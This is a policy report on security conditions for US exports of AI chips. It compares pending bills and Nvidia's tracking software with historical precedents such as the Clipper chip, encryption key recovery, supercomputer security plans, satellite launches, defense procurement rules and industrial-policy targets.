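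The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking equipment, and the U.S. House's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) stresses the lead that the United States and its allies hold in it. The bill would give allies 150 days to bring their controls into line with American ones, which would affect ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. FDD Action (2026) argued that ending repairs to machines already in China could make Huawei's existing equipment obsolete within a few years. Negotiators have since replaced the proposed repair ban with a requirement for American permission, so the effect would depend on how often BIS refused. If the bill slowed Chinese chipmaking, buyers there would have fewer substitutes for American chips, and Washington could attach stricter conditions to exports to them.

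The Chip Security Act wouldn't detect Chinese companies renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centers. The Remote Access Security Act would give Commerce tools to stop this. It isn't among the three bills in the defense package, but AI OVERWATCH has provisions on remote access. The GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones, was dropped from the 2025 defense bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support. A few weeks later, BIS adopted a similar idea in the supply certifications for H200 licenses.

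### The voluntary route

Nvidia and the White House also have an approach that doesn't depend on Congress. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments named after the administration's term for all AI. They agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies must choose their auditors before they know what standards the auditors will apply.

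An auditor could be useful if it checked how Nvidia vets its buyers and follows up on warning signs. But the announced commitments don't require the auditor to look for diverted chips, and an audit of a company's internal controls doesn't count the chips in its customers' data centers. AMD, which also has approval to sell chips to China, is not one of the six.

Nvidia's own measures come closer to the Chip Security Act. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), Nvidia's chief executive told senators that the company had deployed its Fleet Intelligence software against smuggling but that no company could stop smuggling alone. Three days earlier, Nvidia had announced that it would require "neoclouds", companies that mainly rent out AI computing power, to use the software if they operate outside the United States. US officials could use the software's records in audits.

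Nvidia's requirement could cover many chips before Commerce proposes a rule. But a smuggler could enroll machines at a false address, and the software doesn't attest older chips such as the H200. The requirement also leaves out foreign buyers that aren't neoclouds, and Nvidia can relax it at any time. A customer that ignored it would be breaking an agreement with Nvidia, whereas breaking Commerce's rule under the Chip Security Act would be an export violation, with the same fines and prison terms as exporting without a license.

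## What happened when earlier export licenses carried security conditions?

The Chip Security Act would require some way of detecting diversion as a condition of exporting AI chips. American officials attached comparable conditions to exports of encryption, supercomputers and satellites in the 1980s and 1990s. The encryption case is the closest precedent for a location check, because the government asked companies to build a new function into their products.

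### The Clipper chip

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In April 1993, the White House announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let police listen if they had legal authority. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) explains that the government would hold a copy of each chip's key, an arrangement called key escrow. It would split each copy between NIST and the Treasury Department so that neither could decode a call alone. With every call, the chip also sent data that investigators could use to find the right key.

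Use of the chip was voluntary, but the government tried to create a market for it by buying phone equipment that contained it. AT&T already had an encryption device that gave police no access, and officials persuaded the company to switch to Clipper by promising a large order. A government memo released by the privacy group EPIC (1993) describes buying 9,000 devices for about $9 million.

NIST received 320 public comments, of which two were favorable. Many people didn't trust the government with their keys. Whitfield Diffie, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, argued that key escrow brought back the need to trust a third party, which his invention had removed. Companies feared that officials would later make the chip mandatory.

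In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that users could keep the encryption while blocking police access. The receiving chip checked the data block with only a 16-bit code, so a user could try made-up blocks until one passed, which took about 65,000 attempts on average. Designers of on-chip mechanisms for AI chips face the same difficulty, because the person they want to restrict has the device and plenty of time to work on it.

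Blaze later recalled in *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)* that the government was the device's only major customer and left most of its units unopened in storage for more than ten years. AT&T had built the product because of the government's order, but other customers had no reason to buy it as a result of that order.

### Permission to export 56-bit encryption

The government had more to offer companies that wanted to sell abroad. It generally let them export commercial encryption with keys of only 40 bits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a computer that could try every 40-bit key in an hour would need about seven and a half years to try every 56-bit key.

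In October 1996, the Clinton administration offered to let companies export 56-bit encryption products for two years if they committed to developing or marketing products with key recovery, a revised form of key escrow in which private firms could hold the keys. Companies could export products of any key length if those products already had key recovery.

Clinton (1996), *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*, is an executive order that set the terms for moving commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department. It kept the controls in force even where foreign companies sold comparable products, and it set aside the legal provisions that would have let exporters challenge the controls on that basis. Officials had clearly foreseen this objection, but they could not stop the foreign companies from competing.

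The Bureau of Export Administration, which became BIS in 2002, set out the conditions in *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996). Each company had to submit a business plan with milestones and report its progress every six months. A company that fell behind could lose its permission to export. The bureau looked for signs of good faith, such as the scale of a company's research and how soon it would name a keyholder, so a company could satisfy the bureau for a long time without finishing a product.

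The requirements for the finished products were much stricter. The encryption could not work until officials were able to recover the key. The product had to resist attempts to disable key recovery and could not exchange messages with a product whose recovery function had been disabled. Keyholders had to deliver keys within two hours of a lawful government request and keep records for audits. Their staff needed either a security clearance or both a clean criminal record and good credit.

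### What companies promised

Companies signed up quickly. In 1997, the Bureau of Export Administration told Congress that it had received plans from 33 companies, approved 29 and rejected none. Young (1998), in *BXA, UK Ban, McCain-Kerrey*, reproduces a February 1998 speech in which William Reinsch, who ran the bureau, reported 47 approved plans and five pending. Reinsch (1999), in *Security and Freedom Through Encryption Act*, told Congress that by July 1999 the bureau had received plans from more than sixty companies.

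These figures count promises rather than sales. A company could also avoid the bargain by applying for an ordinary license. A company that could get one had less reason to build key recovery. In his 1998 speech, Reinsch reported 2,076 applications for encryption licenses in 1997 and 1,801 approvals, or 87 percent, worth $4.7 billion.

Some companies cooperated while lobbying against the policy. Eleven of them, including Apple, IBM and RSA Data Security, formed the Key Recovery Alliance in October 1996, and it grew to more than fifty members. Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control* describes RSA's chief executive, Jim Bidzos, as also one of the policy's most active opponents. He defended the alliance as a way to sell what governments would allow in an imperfect world. Microsoft led the lobbying against the policy through trade associations and supported civil liberties groups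 that shared its aim.

Security researchers objected to key recovery itself. A 1997 study coordinated by the Center for Democracy and Technology, which had industry funding, warned that it would make systems substantially less secure and more expensive, and that nobody yet had the skill to build it on the scale the government wanted. Reinsch's bureau tried to reduce the danger with its rules for keyholders, but a keyholder with thousands of customers' keys would still have been a valuable target.

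The plan would also work only if other governments adopted it, because foreign customers could otherwise buy products without key recovery from local companies. France supported the American proposal, but Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland opposed it. The European Commission rejected key escrow in October 1997 because it might discourage people from doing business online.

### Why officials gave up

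The two-year bargain was due to expire on December 31, 1998. On that day, a new rule in the Federal Register (1998) abolished the business plans and the six-month reviews. Companies could now export 56-bit products to all but seven countries after a one-time technical review, without promising to build anything. In September 1999, the administration announced that it would allow exports with keys of any length to most customers, and the Bureau of Export Administration (2000) put this into force the following January. The Bureau of Industry and Security later deleted the key recovery exception from its rules as obsolete.

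Foreign competition was the industry's main argument. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in December 1997. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group, paid for part of the survey, and a product count is weak evidence about sales. A joint study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency (NSA) found in 1996 that American software still dominated world markets.

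Brokat, a German company, offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in exported American browsers. According to a 1998 report by a government advisory committee, it won half of the European internet banking market within about four years and then expanded into other software. The committee also found that key recovery had damaged trust in American products generally. Foreign governments and local sellers often told customers in their countries that all American encryption had a back door, although most of it did not.

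Jarvis and Martin conclude that the fear of losing foreign markets was decisive. They interviewed only about a dozen people, many of whom had taken part in the fight, and the interviewees disagreed. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, gave more weight to court rulings against the export rules and to public anger over privacy. Stewart Baker, the agency's former general counsel, thought nobody had examined the industry's argument closely. He suggested that a foreign buyer might have accepted key escrow if its own government had controlled access to the keys.

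The government's offer of permission to export 56-bit products also became much less valuable once customers knew that a well-funded criminal could break the encryption. In July 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, used a machine that cost less than $250,000 to find a 56-bit key in under three days.

In 1998, officials kept some restrictions but let companies export encryption of any strength to banks, insurers, hospitals and online merchants in 46 countries, with or without key recovery. Reinsch said banks had a history of helping authorities who needed information about crimes. In effect, he judged the customer instead of setting a condition on the product, so companies needed no new engineering and foreign buyers had no back door to fear.

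A location check would impose less on buyers than key recovery did, and buyers have fewer substitutes for Nvidia's chips than they had for American encryption. But in the 1990s, rumors of back doors spread to products that had none, and the Chinese government is already suspicious of Nvidia's chips.

### A supercomputer for India's weather service

American supercomputers of the 1980s could forecast the weather or help design nuclear weapons, so the US government allowed their export to some countries only under a security plan, a written agreement that barred certain uses and restricted who could use the machine. For sensitive sales, the plan could also require usage logs and on-site supervision by the supplier's staff.

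India wanted supercomputers to predict the monsoon rains, and President Reagan promised in 1985 to sell it high technology. American officials worried that the machines might help the Soviet Union, which had close ties with India. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* reported in December 1986 that negotiators had tentatively agreed on safeguards for a $15 million machine after a year of deadlock. The two governments signed an agreement in October 1987, days before Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi visited Washington, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*.

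India accepted limits on both the computer and its use. It had asked for the two-processor Cray X-MP/24 but settled for the less powerful, single-processor X-MP/14. In return, it became the first non-Western country to buy an American computer of this class.

The Cray supercomputer went to India's national weather forecasting center, and no public evidence seems to have emerged that anyone there used it for weapons. The safeguards had the advantage of covering one large machine at a known site, doing a job that produced visible results every day. The buyer also needed Cray's engineers to keep it running, which gave them a good reason to be on site.

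The negotiations took about two years for a single computer. The AI chips that BIS had approved for Chinese buyers by May 2026 would fill about 110,000 servers, so nobody could supervise them in the same way. India also looked for an alternative, and in 1988 its government founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing to build supercomputers at home. The center introduced its first, the PARAM 8000, in 1991.

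### When the machines became ordinary

The security plans didn't last, mainly because fast computers became cheap. Johnston noted in the *Nonproliferation Review* that desktop computers of the 1990s matched the supercomputers of the 1980s. Buyers could also reach supercomputer speeds by linking widely available processors. In 1996, a computer from the American company Convex cost $1.5 million, a tenth of the price of India's Cray, and was powerful enough to worry export officials. If a resident supervisor cost $200,000 a year, five years of supervision would add 7 percent to the price of the Cray and 67 percent to the price of the Convex.

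In late 1995, the U.S. government raised the speed at which a computer counted as a supercomputer and stopped requiring security plans for machines that performed fewer than 7,000 million theoretical operations per second. The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site* describes one result. Officials had voted against selling Israel a Cray because the site was off-limits to Americans, who could not have checked how the buyer used the computer. After the change, the sale could go ahead, although Americans still couldn't enter the site. The Wisconsin Project, a research group that campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, had long criticized such sales, but its account shows how changing a performance threshold can remove a safeguard without anyone deciding that the buyer is trustworthy.

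The plans had also never been enough for the riskiest buyers. Convex offered to accept one in order to sell computers to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories, but the US government still refused, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Says “No” to Supercomputers for Russia’s Nuclear Weapon Labs*. One of those laboratories, Arzamas-16, got computers anyway from an IBM subsidiary that sold them without a license. The subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 violations and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million, according to *Export Controls* (1998), a report from GAO, Congress's audit agency.

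Congress tried to restore some checks with the 1998 defense authorization law, which required officials to verify certain computers after shipment. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* notes that some critics considered the safeguards ineffective. By then, the plan most commercial buyers signed was a short certification that they would avoid forbidden uses, though the Bureau of Industry and Security could add conditions for riskier buyers or faster machines.

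One part of the old system resembles the remote-user list in the January 2026 chip rule. In its guidance on computer exports, the Bureau of Industry and Security told exporters to identify any remote users, their locations and how much of the machine they could use. If users at a remote site had full access, that site might need its own addition to the security plan.

On December 22, 1999, the Bureau of Industry and Security made India eligible for a license exception, which let exporters ship many of these computers there without a license. India had tested nuclear weapons only 19 months earlier. The decision seems more like a response to the spread of fast computers than a sign of greater trust.

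### American satellites on Chinese rockets

Satellite makers wanted to use Chinese rockets because they were cheap. In January 1989, the American and Chinese governments reached agreements on prices, liability and technology safeguards, according to the Cox Committee, a House committee that later investigated China's acquisition of American technology. After the Tiananmen Square crackdown that June, each satellite also needed a presidential waiver.

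The Chinese were allowed to launch the satellites but not to examine them. Defense Department monitors traveled to the launch sites, and the satellite makers hired guards to control access. The safeguards also barred American companies from helping improve the rockets, because ballistic missiles use much of the same technology.

On February 15, 1996, a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral for Intelsat, an international satellite operator, tilted after takeoff and hit a hillside village. It exploded with a force comparable to 20 tons of TNT, according to *Satellites, Security, and Scandal* (Lamb 2019). China's state launch company blamed a broken wire in the rocket's guidance system, but insurers wanted outside experts to review the finding before they covered another launch, and Loral led the review.

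Loral denied giving China missile technology but admitted that its review committee had sent the Chinese a report before consulting the State Department's licensing officials, against company policy. The Congressional Research Service (1998) reports both this admission and the Clinton administration's assurance that licensing and Defense Department monitoring ruled out any such help. Hughes, another American satellite maker, had carried out a similar review after a launch failure in January 1995. A Commerce Department official had apparently cleared Hughes's disclosures without consulting the State or Defense Departments.

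The monitors were there to protect a satellite at a launch site, but the sensitive information got out through an accident report. The companies also had a commercial reason to do what the license forbade. They needed reliable rockets for their next satellites, and they knew enough to help the Chinese build them.

The Cox Committee found problems at the launch sites too, including unauthorized access. It also noted that American and Chinese engineers had held technical discussions before the government issued the export licenses, so the license conditions could hardly have controlled those discussions.

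The damage is harder to judge. After failures in 1992, 1995 and 1996, China reported 28 successful launches in a row, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*. The American reviews may have helped, but Chinese engineers were investigating the same failures and might have fixed the rockets anyway.

In response, Congress moved satellite licensing from the Commerce Department to the State Department, effective March 1999, which put satellites back under the rules for weapons. Loral agreed to a $20 million fine in 2002. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, agreed to pay $32 million in 2003, eight years after the first review. Fines that come so late probably have little influence on an engineer who has to decide within days what to put in a report.

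The stricter rules applied to sales to allies as well as to China, and American satellite makers complained that they were losing customers. A European manufacturer began to build satellites without controlled American parts and launched them on Chinese rockets. A law signed in January 2013 allowed most commercial satellites to return to the Commerce Department's control but kept the ban on launching them from China.

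## What have defense procurement and industrial policy achieved with conditions?

A government that buys chips can put its conditions in the purchase contract, and the supplier accepts them to win the order. If the supplier breaks them, the agency can refuse to pay, cancel the contract or bar the firm from future ones. A firm that lies about its compliance can owe three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act. Unlike an export regulator, which punishes firms for selling without permission, a buyer can switch to another supplier if there is one.

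Procurement conditions are limited because they generally cover only what the government buys. In 1962, the US government bought every integrated circuit that American companies produced, mostly for missiles and spacecraft. The military now accounts for an estimated share of about 1 percent of world chip demand. Mak (2015), in *Trusted Defense Microelectronics*, told Congress on behalf of its audit agency that military orders are small, unusual and sometimes for parts nobody else wants, so they have very little influence on the commercial market.

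AI chips would raise the same problem. An agency could refuse to buy servers whose chips can't report their location, but chips in federal data centers are among the least likely to be smuggled. Government orders could still pay for the first large deployment of a location check and show whether it works. But they don't guarantee that private buyers will follow, as the unopened Clipper devices showed.

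### The Trusted Foundry program

In 2004, the Defense Department and the NSA started the Trusted Foundry program to get custom chips for weapons and intelligence systems without the risk that someone would steal or alter the designs. IBM was the only US-based company that could make the most advanced chips they needed, so it got the contract. The program judged whether a chip could be trusted by the people and processes behind it, for example by requiring security clearances for factories and their staff.

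The department began accrediting other suppliers in 2006 and had 64 accredited suppliers, including IBM, by August 2014. But few defense contractors used the others, because only IBM offered the leading-edge technology they wanted. Accreditation also didn't guarantee orders. According to *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (Blessing, 2025), it only let a firm use its trusted status when bidding.

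An advisory board warned in 2005 that the Defense Department had no overall plan for its chip supply. In October 2014, IBM announced that it would transfer its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, a company owned by the government of Abu Dhabi. The business was losing so much money that IBM paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take it. Federal officials reviewed the deal on national security grounds and approved it in 2015. GlobalFoundries set up an American subsidiary under a special security agreement, and the subsidiary took over IBM's contract on the same terms.

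The security conditions therefore survived a change of owner, but they couldn't make the new owner keep investing in better technology. Potomac Institute's *Trusted State-of-the-Art Foundry Access* (2018) estimated that the contract brought in less than 2 percent of GlobalFoundries' revenue, and either side could end it each year. In August 2018, the company stopped developing chips more advanced than its 12-nanometer generation. The next year it agreed to sell its factory in East Fishkill, New York, one of the program's two trusted plants. The department lost its guaranteed access to the newest chips because of a commercial decision it had almost no say in.

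The Potomac Institute recommended split fabrication to reduce dependence on any single foundry. A commercial factory would make the transistors, and a secure government plant would add the wiring that connects them, so the commercial factory would never have the complete design. The institute had already proposed this in 2015, and the department had not carried out all of its recommendations.

The department also excused its own contractors from conditions. A 2012 instruction required custom chips in important systems to come from a trusted foundry, but Blessing found that officials often waived the requirement because of cost or schedule. A 2024 revision required contractors to get approval from the head of the relevant military department or agency before buying from a supplier that wasn't trusted. A separate 2025 instruction requires evidence that such chips are safe, but the same officials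 can waive that requirement too.

The program has probably protected the chips it covered, though public records don't provide a good way to measure this. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) concluded that the program limited the Defense Department's choice of partners. The department nevertheless gave GlobalFoundries another ten-year contract in 2023, the third in a row according to I-Connect007's *U.S. Government Awards GlobalFoundries New $3.1 Billion, 10-Year Contract*. At $310 million a year, the contract would be worth about 4 percent of the company's 2023 revenue. It covers 12-nanometer and older chips, so it can't supply modern AI processors.

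### Intel's Secure Enclave

To regain access to the newest chips, the Defense Department turned to Intel. Albon (2024), in *Pentagon to oversee $3 billion effort to strengthen microchip supply*, reported that the Secure Enclave program would use CHIPS Act money to build a complete production line for the military's advanced chips. The Defense and Commerce Departments manage the program together.

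Intel had already joined RAMP-C, a program meant to show that the military could safely have chips made in a commercial factory instead of a closed one. The program ended in July 2026. *Intel Foundry Wraps RAMP-C, Shifts Focus to Secure Enclave* (Smith, 2026) reported that customers who had designed prototypes for Intel's 18A process, its most advanced in production, could move on to larger volumes under Secure Enclave. If this works, the military will share factories with commercial customers, which should make the supplier less likely to abandon the technology.

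In August 2025, the government used the $3.2 billion Secure Enclave award and $5.7 billion of unpaid CHIPS grants to buy Intel shares at $20.47 each. It also gave up many of the conditions it had negotiated nine months earlier. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), the government removed the project milestones, the profit sharing and the workforce requirements that went beyond existing law. It kept the guardrails, the ban on spending the money on dividends or buybacks, and the limits on selling control of the company to prohibited buyers.

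Intel announced that the clawback terms on the $2.2 billion it had already received would disappear, although according to its filing, breaking the remaining duties could still lead to repayment. The Commerce Department paid out the $5.7 billion all at once, so it could no longer withhold installments. The conditions that Congress had written into the law survived, along with a minority of those that officials had negotiated.

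The Secure Enclave program still pays Intel in stages. Intel put 158.7 million shares into escrow with a third party, and the government receives them as Intel does the work and gets paid. Intel's share price has since risen so much that Intel (2026) recorded a loss of $13.6 billion on the escrowed shares in the first half of 2026, or at least $86 per share. For each $20.47 it earns under the program, Intel now hands over stock worth more than four times as much, so it has little financial reason to hurry, although it must still deliver.

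### When contractors grade their own security

Companies that handle sensitive but unclassified military information have had to meet 110 cybersecurity requirements since the end of 2017. At first the Defense Department mostly relied on the companies' own assurances that they complied. In 2019, its inspector general found that contractors did not consistently fix known weaknesses or use basic protections such as a second login step.

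One case shows how far a self-reported score could be from the real one. Contractors score themselves on a scale from −203 to 110, and in January 2021 the defense contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104. An outside consultant told the company in July 2022 that its real score was −142. MORSECORP didn't correct the figure until June 2023, after receiving a government subpoena, and it later paid $4.6 million to settle a False Claims Act case. One company isn't a representative sample, but its first score would have reassured any official who checked the database.

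The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it began developing in 2019. Under the plan, many contractors would have to pass an independent assessment before they could win contracts. The first phase, which began in November 2025, relied mainly on self-assessment. The second, due on November 10, 2026, would have introduced the independent assessments. In March, GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) warned that the department still had to address outside factors that could hinder the program.

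On July 13, 2026, the Defense Department suspended the second phase of CMMC. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reported that government research had suggested the policy would drive many businesses out of defense work. Small firms objected to the complexity and cost, which one estimate put at over $7 billion. Wakeman (2026), in *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*, noted that the self-assessments would stay. According to *About CMMC*, from the Department of War (the administration's new name for the Defense Department), the government will also assess some contractors itself. SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026) described the review of the program as still under way on August 31.

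The suspension shows that a buyer who depends on many small suppliers may not be able to insist on outside assessment. It doesn't show that such assessment fails to improve security, because the department never used it widely enough to find out. A regulator of AI chips would have an easier task, because only a handful of companies design the chips, and Nvidia can afford an audit far more easily than a machine shop with 20 employees. But most of the security duties in the H200 licenses fall on the buyers abroad, and BIS accepts the buyers' own descriptions much as the Defense Department accepted its contractors' scores.

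### Bans on Chinese equipment and chips

Congress has twice used federal purchasing to push Chinese technology out of American supply chains. Section 889 of the 2019 defense authorization law covers telecommunications and surveillance equipment. Section 5949 of the 2023 law covers chips. In February 2026, the FAR Council, the group of agencies that writes federal purchasing rules, proposed a rule to carry out Section 5949.

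| | Section 889 | Section 5949 |
|---|---|---|
| Main companies named | Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision, Dahua | The chipmakers SMIC, CXMT and YMTC |
| Start | August 2019 for products the government buys; August 2020 for equipment contractors use | December 23, 2027 |
| Reach beyond the product sold | Contractors may not use the equipment, even in unrelated work | Products in critical systems may not use other products that contain the chips |
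| Time to report a discovery | One business day | 72 hours, as proposed |
| Waivers by agency heads | Once per case, ending by August 2022 at the latest | Up to two years each, renewable |

The second stage of Section 889 is the most interesting for chip security because it reaches beyond what the government buys. A company that wants federal contracts has to keep Huawei equipment out of its own offices as well as the products it sells to agencies. Congress could take a similar approach to AI chips by barring agencies from renting computing power from any cloud company that operates chips abroad without location checks. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell cloud services to the government, so federal purchases could influence many more chips than the government itself uses. But the rule would not affect cloud companies that do no federal business, and some of those are probably likelier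 to buy smuggled chips.

Section 889 also imposed costs on companies with no federal contracts. Small rural phone carriers had built their networks with cheap Huawei and ZTE equipment. Congress set aside $1.9 billion to help them replace it, on the condition that they remove and destroy the old equipment and report their progress. Approved claims came to $4.98 billion, so the Federal Communications Commission could at first pay only about 40 percent of each one. Carriers asked for more time, and Congress didn't add the remaining money until December 2024. Compliance with other security conditions is likely to be delayed in the same way if it costs more than the subsidy meant to pay for it.

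For chips, the hard part is finding out which ones a product contains. Inside Government Contracts, a law firm's blog, reported that in 2024 the FAR Council expected up to 20 percent of the chips in affected products to violate the coming ban. The FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026) would require bidders to make a "reasonable inquiry" into their supply chains and certify the result. They could search suppliers' websites, use supply-chain tracing tools or ask their suppliers. The council has also considered a public list of organizations that certify their products as free of banned chips. Contractors could rely on that list unless they had reason to doubt an entry.

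The council estimates that the rule would cost about $1.86 billion over ten years, including $530 million in the first. Contractors and other private parties would bear 97 percent of the cost. The money would pay for records and certifications, and nobody would have to open a device to look at the chips. The proposal would also protect contractors from civil liability when they report a banned chip in someone else's product. For a product it made itself, a contractor would also have to show a serious effort to find and remove the chips. Export licenses could use the same protection, because a seller that discovers a missing shipment of AI chips currently has some reason to keep quiet.

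Certain suppliers with ties to the banned chips would have to disclose them to private customers too. A company could do this on its website or in its sales agreements, and customers could then decide whether to buy.

### What the waivers asked for

Section 889 let agency heads grant contractors temporary waivers on certain conditions. A contractor had to justify its need for more time, describe all the banned equipment in its supply chain and submit a plan to phase it out. The agency then had to send that information to Congress. No agency head could extend a waiver past August 2022.

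The Director of National Intelligence could also grant waivers, without a deadline or a phase-out plan, if they served national security. In August 2020, the director let the Defense Department keep buying goods it considered low-risk, such as food and clothing, for an initial six weeks. The foreign aid agency USAID received a longer waiver because Huawei equipment is hard to avoid in many of the countries where the agency worked. The Defense Department's waiver limited what it could buy but didn't require its contractors to replace anything.

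No Section 5949 waivers have been needed yet, because the ban hasn't started. According to the FAR Council, an agency head could grant a waiver only after finding that no compliant product was available when needed at a reasonable price and that the waiver wouldn't compromise critical national security interests. Five senior officials, including the secretaries of defense and commerce, could grant broader waivers on national security grounds. The bidder would have to disclose what it knows about the banned chip, its risks and possible alternatives, but the tests the council describes don't include a plan to phase the chip out.

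The council calls the waivers a "bridge" to compliance, but agencies could keep renewing them. Commercial products without an alternative source would automatically get an extra year, until December 2028. CXMT and YMTC make memory chips, and Intel listed an industry-wide memory shortage among its risks in July 2026. If the shortage lasts, agencies will find it easy to show that compliant memory is too expensive, and the ban may begin with many exceptions.

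### SEMATECH

Purchasing conditions require a safe product, while industrial policy usually requires a result, such as more exports or better factories. The best-known American attempt in the chip industry was SEMATECH, a research consortium that fourteen American companies formed in 1987 because Japanese competitors were overtaking them. The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, provided about $100 million a year. The members together matched it, each contributing about 1 percent of its chip sales, up to a limit. For years, foreign-owned companies could not join.

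The group's main technical target, which was easy to measure, was to make chips with features 0.35 micrometers wide on American-made equipment. It met this target in 1993. But the government didn't require each member to build a factory, share profits or sell chips to the military, and members could use the research results however they liked.

The federal government never withdrew SEMATECH's funding for poor performance. In 1994, SEMATECH's board decided to decline federal funding after fiscal year 1996. Some members had already left by then, partly because they disagreed with the group's growing emphasis on helping equipment suppliers.

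American chipmakers regained their lead in world sales in the early 1990s, but economists disagree about how much credit SEMATECH deserves. Intel's success in microprocessors and South Korean competition with Japanese memory makers also contributed. Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated in 1996 that membership led companies to cut their own research spending by around $300 million in total. This could mean they stopped duplicating each other's work, which is efficient. It also suggests they might have paid for the consortium without the government, as they eventually did.

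SEMATECH is a better model for developing security features than for requiring them. A similar group could share the cost of designing tamper-evident enclosures, with a measurable goal such as withstanding an independent laboratory's attacks for a set number of hours. A separate rule would have to require their installation.

### A market-share target for Japan

In September 1986, the United States and Japan signed an agreement to stop Japanese firms from selling chips below cost and to open Japan's market to foreign ones. A confidential side letter recorded the American industry's expectation that foreign companies would supply slightly more than 20 percent of Japan's chips within five years, up from under 10 percent at the time. The American government treated this as a commitment, while the Japanese government maintained that it had only acknowledged the industry's expectation.

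The target was a number that both governments could check, although they calculated it differently. It was a strange target for a government to accept, because private Japanese companies decided whose chips to buy and officials in Tokyo could only urge them to buy more foreign ones.

In April 1987, President Reagan imposed 100 percent tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese goods, including computers and televisions. He lifted some of them later that year after cut-price chip sales in other countries declined, but kept tariffs on $165 million of goods because foreign companies' share of Japan's chip market had barely changed. Few other conditions in this history were enforced so quickly and visibly. The tariffs worked partly because they hit large electronics companies that also bought chips and so could fix the problem.

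The two countries signed a new agreement in 1991 that openly mentioned the 20 percent figure and set a date of the end of 1992. The foreign share reached 20.2 percent in the last quarter of that year. Laura Tyson, an economist who later advised President Clinton, thought the agreement had helped American firms get into a closed market. Irwin was more critical, arguing that the pricing rules had raised the cost of memory chips for American computer makers and increased the profits of the Japanese companies they were supposed to restrain. He also warned that numerical targets would encourage other industries to demand guaranteed shares of foreign markets.

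The 20 percent target created pressure to buy foreign chips, but not necessarily to make lasting changes that would open the market. A chip-security target could have the same flaw. If a license required 95 percent of chips to answer a location check each month, a buyer could meet the target without ever explaining what happened to the other 5 percent. In a shipment of 10,000, that would be 500 chips, enough to fill about 60 servers.

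### Export targets in South Korea

South Korea's government used conditions more forcefully than any of these American programs. Starting in the 1960s, it set export targets for industries and often for individual firms, and President Park Chung-hee reviewed progress at monthly meetings with ministers and business leaders. In the late 1960s, exporters could borrow at around 6 percent interest, while ordinary bank loans cost about 25 percent.

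Exports were a good thing to measure because customs records and foreign payments made them hard to fake. To meet its target, a firm had to make a product that foreign customers wanted, not just sell to a friendly official. Some firms still gamed the system by selling abroad at a loss and recovering the money from Korean customers, whom trade barriers kept from buying cheaper imports.

The South Korean government could also punish failure. It controlled the banks, so a company that disappointed officials could lose its cheap credit and perhaps face a tax audit. When the carmaker Shinjin got into trouble in the 1970s, a state bank took over its stake in a joint venture with General Motors and later passed it to Daewoo. The economist Alice Amsden argued in *Asia's Next Giant* (1989) that this discipline set the country apart, because few of the many developing countries that subsidized their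 industries insisted on results.

Other scholars doubt that the government always punished companies for the right reasons. In 1985, it broke up Kukje, one of the largest business groups, officially because of its debts, but Kukje's chairman had reportedly given too little to causes favored by the president. The Constitutional Court ruled in 1993 that the breakup had been unconstitutional. A government strong enough to enforce any condition could also use that power to punish companies for political reasons.

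Newer research supports the subsidies more clearly than the conditions. Nathan Lane found that the heavy industries the South Korean government targeted between 1973 and 1979 grew faster than others and stayed larger after the support ended. But the favored industries received both cheap credit and pressure to perform, so his comparison can't show how much the pressure added.

Korean firms constantly needed new loans, and each one gave officials another chance to enforce their terms. An American chip factory gets a grant once, and it covers perhaps a tenth of the factory's cost. Export licenses are closer to the Korean system because companies must keep applying for them to continue shipping. But Park's officials could check a firm's results in monthly export statistics, while BIS has no similar record of the chip thefts its conditions prevent.

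## What does the law allow the government to demand?

South Korea's officials could set almost any condition, and a court objected only years later. American officials need authority from Congress for each condition, and the Constitution forbids a few conditions outright. The law generally gives the Commerce Department more freedom with export licenses than with subsidies. The table grades the main types of condition. "Contestable" means both sides would have a serious argument in court.

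| Condition | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Customer safeguards and records as terms of a license | Clearly allowed | Export law authorizes license conditions |
| A location check on a licensed chip that can already support one | Clearly allowed | The same power |
| A new hardware function in every advanced chip exported | Contestable | Congress has not mentioned chip design |
| A security function in chips sold inside the United States | Needs a statute | Export law doesn't cover domestic sales |
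| A fee for a license | Needs a statute | Current law bans it, and no statute could authorize a tax on exports |
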